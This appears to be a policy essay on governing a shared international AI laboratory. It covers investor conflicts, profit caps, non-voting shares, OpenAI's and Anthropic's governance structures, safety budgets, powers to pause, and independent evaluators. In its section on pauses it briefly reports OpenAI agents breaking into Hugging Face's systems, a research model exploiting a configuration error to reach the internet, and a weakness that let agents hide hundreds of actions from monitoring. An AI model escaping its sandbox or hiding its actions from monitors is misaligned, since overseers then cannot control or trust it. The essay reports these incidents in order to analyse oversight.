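A rival AI company that owns shares in the laboratory may vote to delay a model because the delay helps its own sales. Suppose it owns 10 per cent, and a six-month delay would cost it $20 million as a shareholder but bring it $60 million in profit from customers who buy its own model instead. It would gain $40 million overall, so it would vote to delay a safe model as readily as a dangerous one. The other members would learn nothing about the danger from its vote, and after a few such votes they might start to ignore real warnings.

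A rival that backs the laboratory also gains information about it. The FTC staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. In the racing model, such knowledge increases the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent when neither team knows anything to 67 per cent when both know everything. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, but leaving a board does not end this access, because a company that rents out the computers can see when a large training run begins.

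Giving investors a share of the profits but no votes removes only part of the conflict. Court documents made public in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Google could not vote to delay Anthropic's models, but it still supplied computing to Anthropic, its competitor. A shared laboratory will probably need rival companies in some role, if only to lend it their models. They cause fewer problems as donors, as in the British Alignment Project, because the project's researchers do not compete with them for customers.

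### Sovereign wealth funds

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, belong to governments that may want data centres, chips or influence as well as a return. Otherwise, they look like ideal owners in the release-or-wait model, because they hold assets all over the world and can wait for decades.

A company's need for money can weaken its objections to particular investors, as happened at Anthropic. The company had earlier declined Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message leaked to WIRED that it would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he accepted this would "enrich dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success"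 was a difficult principle to run a business on. He had argued before then that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, calls the change an ethical reversal.

Amodei's reason was that Anthropic needed very large sums to stay at the frontier and that its rivals were already taking Gulf money. He distinguished a purely financial stake from one that brought control, but recognised that the hope of more money in later rounds could give an investor soft power. That risk is greatest for a frontier laboratory, because its costs may multiply within a few years.

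Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, alongside the Ontario teachers' pension fund. MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi that also invests in OpenAI, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026. Abu Dhabi had owned part of Anthropic since 2024, when a company belonging to another of the emirate's funds bought the largest block of the shares sold by the bankrupt exchange FTX. A founder that wants to keep out certain states therefore has to control the resale of shares as well as their first sale.

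The effect on safety is uncertain. There is no public evidence that a Gulf fund has asked Anthropic to release a model early, and a fund that backs several rivals has less reason than most investors to want any one of them to rush. The larger concern is who gets to use very capable AI, and for what. A state that uses AI to watch its citizens could ask for early access or a local data centre as a condition of its next investment.

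In a shared laboratory, the same government might sit on the council and own shares through its fund. Giving the fund non-voting shares would then achieve little, since the government would already have a vote on the council. If the council decided to hold back a model that this government wanted, the government could still have its fund refuse to invest in the next round, and the other members would know this before they voted.

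## Limits on investors' profits and votes

Founders of AI companies have tried four ways to stop investors from deciding how fast a company moves: capping investors' profits, selling them shares without votes, putting a non-profit in control, and letting an independent trust choose most of the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have used all four between them, and their experience is the closest evidence available on how these methods might work in a shared laboratory that needs private money.

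### How a return cap changes the choice

Suppose investors put $1 billion into a laboratory that can follow one of two plans. The careful plan is certain to return $4 billion. The hasty plan has a 30 per cent chance of returning $20 billion and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the hasty plan has an expected return of $6 billion, so the investors prefer it. If a cap limits them to ten times their investment, they receive only $10 billion when the hasty plan succeeds. Its expected return to them is then $3 billion, so they prefer the careful plan. With a cap of a hundred times their investment, they would still prefer the hasty plan, because neither plan returns enough to reach the cap.

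| Cap | Careful plan, $ billion | Hasty plan, $ billion expected | Investors prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | Haste |
| 100 times | 4 | 6 | Haste |
| 15 times | 4 | 4.5 | Haste |
| 10 times | 4 | 3 | Care |
| 3 times | 3 | 0.9 | Care |

In this example the cap works if it is below about 13 times the investment, which is the careful plan's fourfold return divided by the 30 per cent chance that the hasty plan succeeds. If that chance were 50 per cent, the cap would need to be below eight times. The founders must set the cap years before anyone knows the careful plan's return or the hasty plan's chance of success.

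A cap on profits discourages investors from gambling for enormous returns, but it does not remove every reason to hurry. Investors who expect to reach the cap still want to reach it soon. At 8 per cent interest, a six-month delay makes a $10 billion payment worth about $0.38 billion less to them, and a better product cannot make up the loss because the cap stops them from earning more. The founders could remove this pressure by letting the cap rise each year with interest. Investors who have already received the full amount present a different problem, because they no longer have a stake that a disaster could destroy.

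### OpenAI's cap, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. In March 2019 it set up a company under the non-profit's control to raise money for compute. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and everything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

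OpenAI grew so much that even a cap of 100 times the original investment could have limited investors' returns. Suppose an early investor bought in when the company was worth $1 billion, and later share issues halved the investor's percentage. At the $852 billion valuation given in The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, the investor's stake would be worth 426 times the original investment without a cap.

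Later investors accepted much lower limits. Under documents that Fortune described in January 2023, Microsoft could receive up to $92 billion in profit on $13 billion invested, about seven times that amount, and the other investors could receive up to $150 billion. A sevenfold cap would be low enough to favour care in the example above. But Microsoft also sold computing to OpenAI and used OpenAI's models in its own products, and the cap did not cover its earnings from either.

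OpenAI then loosened the cap and later removed it. According to press reports in 2023, it had agreed to let the cap rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. In October 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let them ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a plan to issue ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported in its newsletter that up to $30 billion of funding led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, depended on the change. Altman described the change as a simplification that would help OpenAI raise capital. The restructuring took effect in October 2025.

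The non-profit gave up its claim on the excess profits in exchange for about 26 per cent of the company. Under the 2023 terms, investors could have taken out about $255 billion, including Microsoft's original $13 billion, and the non-profit would have owned the rest. The table compares the two arrangements but leaves out the claims of employees and later investors, which would reduce the non-profit's income under the cap.

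| Total that OpenAI ever pays out, $ billion | To the non-profit with the 2023 caps | To the non-profit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 52 |
| 345 | 90 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 745 | 260 |

OpenAI's non-profit is better off with shares than with the cap on investors' profits if the company is only moderately successful. It gave up the most in the case the founders designed the cap for, in which AI makes one company extraordinarily rich.

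OpenAI's cap on investors' profits failed because it restricted the same people whose money OpenAI needed next. The public, which would have benefited from the non-profit's share, was not represented in the negotiations.

### Shares without votes

Google has long held only non-voting shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must file before selling shares to the public, calls these shares Class N and says that "strategic business partners" hold most of them. Except that they carry no votes, they are nearly identical to the Class A shares that the public can buy.

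Owners of non-voting shares can still sue directors who breach their duties. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, they can also vote on changes to the company's charter that would harm the rights of their class. Judges interpret this right narrowly. In 2024 Delaware's Supreme Court rejected a claim by owners of non-voting shares in Snap, the company behind Snapchat, who wanted a separate vote on a change that shielded its officers from some lawsuits. The court held that the right to sue officers belonged to shareholders in general rather than specifically to that class.

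A non-voting Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. A shared laboratory that wanted to permanently deny investors votes would have to omit this kind of conversion clause, which would make the shares harder to sell.

Investors' strongest remaining power is to refuse the next request for money. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with about $70 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. It held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before its shares went on sale, so no investor could force it to change course this year by withholding money. But the full commitment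 equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Unless revenue keeps growing very fast, Anthropic will need investors and lenders again.

Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic as suppliers as well as investors. The Tech Portal puts their stakes in the company at more than $100 billion each. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for cloud computing.

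Non-voting shares have lasted better than OpenAI's cap on investors' profits. Google accepted them when Anthropic was much smaller, and Anthropic still had them when it listed. An investor loses little by giving up votes if it expects the founders to raise the value of its shares anyway, whereas a cap limits how much it gains from that rise.

### A non-profit in control

From 2019 OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed the other two from their posts, Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman then resigned from the company.

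Investors had no vote when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but the staff had a great deal of money at stake. An investment firm was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for jobs that Microsoft had offered them. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

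A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its powers. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. We therefore cannot learn from this case what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model and explained why. But the case suggests that directors cannot enforce a decision if most of the staff can move to a wealthy backer. A shared laboratory could reduce this risk by paying staff salaries without shares and by making its backers promise not to recruit its staff during a dispute.

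In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the non-profit sell its control of the company. Former employees and civil-society groups objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI withdrew that part of the plan. The Center for AI Safety warned that the new version might still weaken the non-profit by limiting its influence to choosing directors. Under the old structure, the non-profit had directly overseen the development and release of models.

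The plan also needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it works. Both have a legal duty to protect charitable assets. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, on several conditions:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' profit.
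- A safety committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or halt its release. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The second condition is stricter than anything in ordinary company law, under which directors who ignore profit can expect to be sued. The fourth is weak because it allows nearly everyone on the foundation's board to run the company as well. Even the independent directors have a conflict of interest, because the foundation owns OpenAI shares. Enforcement depends on two officials elected by the voters of two American states, and the rest of the world has no part in it.

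### Musk's lawsuit

Private enforcement has so far failed. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it $38 million before leaving its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its promise to remain a non-profit. He wanted the court to remove Sam Altman, undo the 2025 restructuring and award damages. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) puts the damages sought at up to $134 billion, while The Free Press Journal puts them at $150 billion.

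On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland rejected all of Musk's claims after deliberating for less than two hours, finding that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk argued that he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had been close enough to the company to know much earlier, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, the company he founded in 2023.

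The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise, and Musk announced that he would appeal. The time limit for suing is the most useful part of the case for a shared laboratory. OpenAI changed its structure in several steps over six years, and each step looked modest at the time. A donor who waits to see where such changes lead may lose the right to object to the early ones. A shared laboratory's founders could avoid this by naming a tribunal in advance and letting any member bring a case for as long as a breach continues.

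### Public benefit corporations and xAI

The 2025 restructuring turned OpenAI's company into a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic is one too. Directors of an ordinary American company must mainly serve its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

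This form allows directors to be cautious but does not require it. A director could justify delaying a profitable model by citing the public purpose, or releasing it by arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks. Courts would probably accept either explanation if the director had honestly considered the question.

In Delaware, only shareholders, not people harmed by a model, can sue over how a company balances profit against public benefit. In a listed company, those who sue must own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Many funds own that many, but their managers rarely sue a company for giving profit too much weight. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors accountable to anyone but shareholders.

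A company can also give up benefit corporation status. Delaware used to require two thirds of the votes for this, but since 2020 an ordinary majority has been enough unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Musk registered xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. At that time Musk was already suing OpenAI for putting profit before its mission, in an earlier case that he later withdrew. xAI did not announce the change, and the press took more than a year to notice it. The status is therefore little protection in a company with a few like-minded owners, because they can easily agree to drop it.

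### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic added a second safeguard in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust owns a special class of share, Class T, which earns no profit and generally serves only to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, currently four of seven. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design as outside lawyers, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how it gradually gives this power to experts on AI and ethics.

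NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to persuade the four directors to do it or replace them with people who would. That takes longer than a vote by OpenAI's old board. The delay may be an advantage, because it would give the trustees time to explain themselves to the staff before acting.

The trust was slow to use its powers. In 2024 a note in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticized it for not replacing two trustees who had left or filling an empty seat on the board. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust, Anthropic announced that two more of the original five trustees had left. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains from that group. After reading the company's filing, thezvi judged that the trust looks well suited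 to overseeing a company but not to AI safety. A shared laboratory could set a deadline for filling empty seats and give the trustees technical staff, since a part-time trustee can hardly judge a frontier model from a management summary.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic set up the trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed the trust called this a failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that investors might then be able to cancel the trust whenever it mattered, and that Anthropic had not published how large the majority had to be. AI Lab Watch later read the company's charter and was partly reassured, as it explained in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Once the trust chose three of what were then five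 directors, shareholders could not easily change the charter against the trustees' wishes. They might still have been able to get around this protection through the separate agreement that governs the trust.

Some failsafe is reasonable. The trustees choose their successors, so without one, nobody else could correct them if they became careless or fell under someone's influence. But the people the trust exists to restrain should not have the power to overrule the trustees.

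Anthropic gave its founders more of this power when it listed its shares in November 2026. Seven founders now control a single Class F share through their own company. The share always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues, and elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that the founders decide by majority, so any four of them control the share. Employees received Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. According to thezvi, the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

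The trust should therefore be able to resist outside investors well. It would be much weaker against an alliance of founders and staff, like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic has tried to give that group a reason to care about more than the share price. Its leaders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports, and the employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged. This weakens the personal motive to hurry but does not remove it, because the shares they keep would still be worth a fortune and a higher share price also gives their charities more to spend.

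The founders' control will eventually end. If fewer than three of them remain at Anthropic for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its majority. Directors would then serve three-year terms in three groups, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Until the founders' control ends, Anthropic can use an exemption from the stock exchange's rules that lets its president, Daniela Amodei, sit on the committee that nominates directors, though an independent committee would be a better check.

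### What investors learn from the filings

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its filing on 1 June 2026 and published the full document on 26 October. In it, the company warns buyers that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term, and that it may delay or give up business opportunities for the sake of its purpose. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that an unwanted takeover would be difficult and that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, reports that ordinary shareholders may also find it hard to replace directors and managers.

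Shareholders who bought after reading such warnings would struggle to convince a court that Anthropic had misled them if it later held back a model. But warning that it may put safety first does not commit the company to doing so. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic offers no assurance of achieving its stated purpose, and that buyers have to trust seven people. On the day of the listing Dario Amodei promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure", but no shareholder could enforce that promise.

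OpenAI's investors have less information. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 without deciding when to list. By October, Altman had ruled out a listing that year as "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Investors cannot read the confidential draft, so they cannot yet see how OpenAI would describe the foundation's powers and the attorneys general's conditions to buyers of its shares.

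### What a treaty could make harder to undo

A company can change its charter when its directors and enough of its shareholders agree, but member states usually have to amend a treaty together, often with their parliaments' approval. If the founders of a shared laboratory wrote the limits on investors into its treaty, an investor offering $30 billion could not remove them by negotiating with the management.

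Limits on voting rights are the easiest to protect in this way. One precedent is the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks and was founded by governments under a treaty in 1930. Private shareholders owned part of it for seventy years and received dividends, but only central banks could vote. In 2001 the bank forced the private owners to sell at 16,000 Swiss francs a share. Some of them went to arbitration in The Hague, where the tribunal upheld the purchase but made the bank pay almost 8,000 francs more per share.

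A return cap would benefit most from being written into a treaty, since OpenAI's experience suggests that a company will not keep one for long when it needs money. Nobody can choose the right cap for the next thirty years, so the treaty could set a maximum and let the council choose a lower cap for each new funding round. Some members would still want to raise the maximum, especially those whose own wealth funds held capped shares, and members with such holdings should not be able to vote on it.

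A treaty could also protect a trust that elects directors. It could have someone outside the laboratory fill seats that stay empty, such as the president of the International Court of Justice, who already appoints arbitrators under some treaties and contracts. Non-profit control is harder to copy in an international laboratory. Two attorneys general can enforce the conditions on OpenAI in court, but international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. A treaty that gave the laboratory such immunity without creating a tribunal could leave its mission with less protection than OpenAI's has now. No treaty can stop researchers from resigning or make investors pay for the next round. If all the members want to sell the laboratory, as Intelsat's members did, they can amend the treaty to allow it.

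### What investors would charge

Investors appear to require only a small discount on shares without votes. Google created non-voting shares in 2014, and during the first year they traded on average about 1 per cent below its voting shares. Under a legal settlement, Google paid the owners of the non-voting shares $522 million in compensation. The gap was small partly because Google's founders held a majority of the votes, so other shareholders' votes could not change much.

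Before Anthropic listed, Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less. No such discount was visible in the sale. Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares rose by more than 34 per cent on their first day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The limits may still have lowered the price, since nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. Investors were also buying into one of the fastest-growing companies in history, and a new laboratory run by a committee of governments would probably get worse terms. If it had to sell non-voting shares at a 10 per cent discount, it would give up shares worth €27.8 billion to raise the €25 billion that the frontier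 laboratory needs near the start.

A cap on profits would cost investors far more. Suppose investors in a new laboratory see a 70 per cent chance of losing everything, a 25 per cent chance of getting three times their money and a 5 per cent chance of getting 100 times. Without a cap, they expect 5.75 times their money on average. With a cap of ten times, they expect only 1.25 times. If they insist on an average of at least twice their money, they will refuse any cap below 25 times. In the earlier example, a cap had to be below about 13 times to make investors prefer the careful plan, so these investors would refuse any cap low enough to have that effect.

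Governments could close this gap by guaranteeing to repay investors if the laboratory fails. Investors would then accept a cap of 11 times, but the guarantee would also pay them when a hasty plan failed. In the earlier example, a hasty plan would be worth 30 per cent of $11 billion plus 70 per cent of $1 billion, or $4 billion, the same as a careful one. The guarantee would cancel the effect of the cap and cost governments $700 million on average.

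A grant at the start would work better. If governments gave $375 million of the $1 billion and asked for no profit, investors would put in the other $625 million. With their total return limited to $10 billion, they would expect to receive $1.25 billion, twice what they paid. Because the grant does not depend on what happens later, investors would still prefer the careful plan. With the same odds, governments would have to give about €9.4 billion of the frontier laboratory's initial €25 billion.

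## Protected safety budgets, the power to stop, and payment in stages

Even if its investors have no votes, a laboratory could spend nearly all its money on making models more capable, and its managers could release a model that had failed its tests. The founders therefore need rules about how the laboratory behaves as well as who owns it. For each rule, they have to work out who applies it, what that person measures and how the laboratory might get around it.

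### A safety budget in money and processor hours

A ring-fenced budget is money or compute that the laboratory may spend only on a stated purpose. Suppose a shared laboratory spends €2 billion a year and its founders reserve 30 per cent, or €600 million, for safety research. At the unit prices used earlier, which include security, the full budget would pay for about 25,000 superchips (€1.2 billion a year) and 1,000 staff (€550 million), leaving €250 million for everything else. The superchips would provide about 350 million processor hours a year, at about €3.40 an hour.

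If the floor covers only money, managers can meet it by spending the whole amount on staff. The €600 million would employ almost 1,100 people, but they would have no machines to run their experiments on. Managers could also overcharge the safety team for the laboratory's own machines. If the team spends €360 million on compute at cost, it gets about 105 million hours of machine time. If managers charge double, it gets half as many hours, but the laboratory could still report that it spent 30 per cent on safety.

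A floor in processor hours alone has the opposite fault, because the safety team needs researchers to use them. The founders should therefore require 30 per cent of both hours and money. The team would then have 105 million hours and €240 million for about 430 staff. Its hours would also need to be of the same quality as other teams' hours. For example, an experiment that uses 4,000 processors together for a month would take less than 3 per cent of the team's yearly hours, but the team could not run it on whatever machines were free at night.

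OpenAI made a promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for processors. One of them said that OpenAI had never told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent in each of four years, or very little until the fourth.

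Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share of its compute reserved for safety would have shrunk, because the promise covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of what it has today will be less than 1 per cent of its total after three years. The minimum for safety should therefore be a share of the computing hours the laboratory uses each quarter, and someone outside the management should publish the figure.

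Relabelling is harder to prevent, because much safety work also improves products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. They meant it as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Managers could honestly describe a lot of product development as safety research. If the laboratory already spent €400 million a year making its models follow instructions and give fewer wrong answers, it could count that money towards the floor and add only €200 million.

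A safety board could approve projects in advance, asking whether the laboratory would fund each one anyway to improve its products. Projects that serve both safety and product development might count at half their cost, up to a fifth of the minimum safety budget. Researchers would soon learn how to word proposals to win the board's approval, so outsiders should also compare a sample of approved projects with the computer logs of what each team ran.

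### Who can order a stop

Managers, a safety board and the member states could each have the power to stop a training run or a release. They differ in how fast they can act and in what might make them hesitate.

| Who orders the stop | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Hours | They need results to keep their backers and their jobs |
| Independent safety board | Days | It learns most of what it knows from the managers |
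| Member states by vote | Weeks | They may all want to catch up with a rival |

Managers should always be able to stop work without asking anyone, because they usually see the danger first. The board's power to stop work matters when managers do not want to use theirs. The expert board on scaling and release that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would advise in public, which can make a bad decision embarrassing but cannot prevent it. A board that can stop a run for 90 days gives the members time to read the evidence before the model is on sale.

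In MacAskill's plan, the leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Forethought explains that the switches are there in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI. The plan does not specify whether one founder could use them alone.

That detail matters a lot. Suppose the nine founders decide independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of wanting to shut down the data centres for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. Each also has a 50 per cent chance of wanting to stop a dangerous run.

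| Founders who must agree | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of stopping a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 7% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 91% |
| 6 | Almost 0% | 25% |

A rule that lets any two or three founders stop the machines does much better here than a rule that requires one founder or six. Real governments would not decide independently, because they would read the same reports and some would follow the United States. The last column is therefore too optimistic about the rules for two or three founders. MacAskill would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree to decrypt them. With both rules, a few founders could stop the project, but restarting it would take a large majority.

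The switches are better suited to an attempted takeover than to a failed safety test. Shutting down every data centre would stop the researchers trying to find the fault, and ministers might hesitate to do something so drastic over an ambiguous result. The founders should therefore also create a narrower power to stop one training run or one release.

### What companies did with their promises to pause

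In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with that policy is committed to pausing only when it has little to lose by pausing. If all the leading companies adopt the policy and none has a significant lead, none of them has to pause.

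OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its models for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, had teams of agents try to break out of its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most.

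OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. In a separate review, Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

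OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt probably cost OpenAI more than a pause in training would have, because it had already paid to develop the model. But OpenAI still had earlier models to sell, and a new shared laboratory might have none.

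On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic announced a pause of its own. It moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic gave two main reasons, better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and said that no safety incident prompted the delay, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

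Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, besides delaying pretraining of its next model, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more. It will also try out a rule that, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use the model for safety and security research but not to make the next model more capable.

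Critics doubt how much Anthropic gave up. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. It also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares went on sale. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in an investor filing carries legal risk.

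Investors did not visibly punish the company. WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought, though, because Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that same day.

Companies can stop despite commercial pressure, at least for weeks and sometimes longer. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its lead of several months. Written policies were a poor guide to these delays, since Anthropic delayed models both before and after it weakened its promise. But in each case the company chose what to stop and when to resume. Anthropic also had enough cash to survive a short delay. A shared laboratory with less money would find the same decision much harder.

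In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that if Anthropic came to believe safe AI was impossible, "we would stop", but he names no test that would show this. He wants a law that would let authorities block the training or release of a model that lacked adequate safeguards. The law would also make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A company that trained three such models a year would wait 180 to 270 days in total, compared with 42 under Anthropic's trial rule.

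Some politicians consider this too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The founders of a shared laboratory need not wait for Congress, because their own agreement could include a waiting period and a power to block models.

### Independent evaluators

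All these powers depend on someone knowing that a model is dangerous. An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models and checks its safety work. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let such evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators.

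Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

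Reviewers with this kind of access can learn things that outsiders would struggle to find out. After METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. CNA carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

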